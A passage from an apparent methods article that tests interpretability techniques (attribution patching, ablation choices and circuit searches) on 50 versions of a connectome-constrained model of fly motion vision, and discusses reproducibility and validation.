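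Attribution patching was good at picking out the 20 most important classes, but its estimates of the size of each effect were much more sensitive to the choice of replacement. Dhawan measured the true effects by replacing each connection's signal with its average from other clips. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those effects when they were calculated for the same replacement, but only 0.13 when they were calculated for replacement with zeros.

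The complete list still didn't identify a circuit. When Dhawan kept the connections with the largest true effects and set the others to zero, it took a median of 320 classes, more than half of the total, to reproduce the model's responses to moving patterns.

Another replacement made the circuits look far smaller. When Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average from the same clip, a search found 16 circuits that seemed to work, typically with four or five connection classes. But 13 of them had no path from the light receptors to the decoder. The averages contained information about the clip, and this information produced the right answer. Researchers who find a surprisingly small circuit should check that the input can reach the output through it.

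#### Circuits in all 50 versions

Dhawan then searched every version for a set of cell types that preserves the tuning of T4 and T5. Each search started with 21 types (T4, T5 and the first stages of the visual system) and added up to 15 more. A set met the criterion if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept half or more of their direction selectivity and a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the original.

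The table compares some of the results with predictions that Dhawan wrote into the scripts before running them. Nobody outside the project registered these predictions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Silencing T4 and T5 badly disrupts motion detection in every version | It did in 40 of 50 |
| The known motion pathway alone meets the tuning criterion in at least 7 of the 10 main versions | 1 of 10, and 4 of all 50 |
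| A search that adds up to 10 types succeeds in at least 7 of the 10 main versions | 6 of 10; with up to 15 added types, 25 of all 50 |
| Random sets of types usually fail | They did |

All 25 successful circuits included the cell type Mi1, and 23 included TmY15. The other types varied. The 25 versions in which the search failed may still have such a circuit, because the search added one type at a time and could have missed types that only work in combination. The known motion pathway also did clearly better than chance, beating all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 versions.

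The criterion is lenient in that it sets no upper limit on how strongly the cells respond. When Dhawan rechecked six of the successful circuits and required responses between half and twice their original strength, only two passed.

A circuit can also pass when the whole version differs from a fly, because the criterion compares each circuit only with the version it came from. Across all versions, 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of those in real flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The match was better (51 of 80) in the ten versions that rank best on an error score supplied with the model. This may partly explain why the results of Lappalainen and colleagues, who focused on the ten best performers, look more consistent.

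However, similar performance on the task doesn't reliably identify the versions of the model whose tuning matches experiments, according to *FlyHack*'s summary of *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026). Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii retrained the model many times for that paper.

### Validation with full access

Researchers can use the same basic tests for brains as for artificial networks, such as holding out data, comparing an intervention with a control and repeating the work in other individuals. For example, *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether models of the cortex can predict what happens when experimenters silence brain areas with light, without using data from the silencing to fit the models. Restricting inhibitory neurons to connections within their own area improved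 the predictions, while some other biological details made no clear difference or made the predictions worse.

Full access makes it easier to test every component, return to the same network later and train new ones to see what recurs. But the same calculation on a graphics processor can give slightly different results each time, so Dhawan ran every intervention three times. The 20 most important connection classes were the same in each run, but the order of the weakest ones was not reliable.

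Knowing the training data also depends on someone keeping records. This is easy to do during training, but missing records are usually impossible to recover later. The released files for the fly model don't show which clips each version trained on. The most likely reconstruction of the training data includes 11 of the 16 clips in the original test set, so researchers can no longer rely on that set to test the model on unseen data.

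Researchers with more access to a network still have to decide which parts belong in the explanation. In six versions of the fly model, the successful circuits added four to nine cell types, which came with 71 to 164 connection classes. Dhawan could remove all but 13 to 31 of those classes and still meet the criterion. A researcher could describe either the cell types or the connections as the circuit. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level at which a description stays the same across networks, because different components sometimes carry out the same algorithm.

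More data also does not produce a hypothesis. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have become much better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a mechanistic theory that links it to intelligent behaviour. Researchers who study trained networks can record everything, but they still have to come up with an explanation and work out how it could fail.

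A model of a real brain also has to be tested against the animal, because interventions on the simulated fly can show how the simulation works but not whether the insect works the same way. To choose informative experiments, researchers could look for patterns to which the 50 versions respond differently, show those patterns to real flies, and discard the versions that predict the wrong response.
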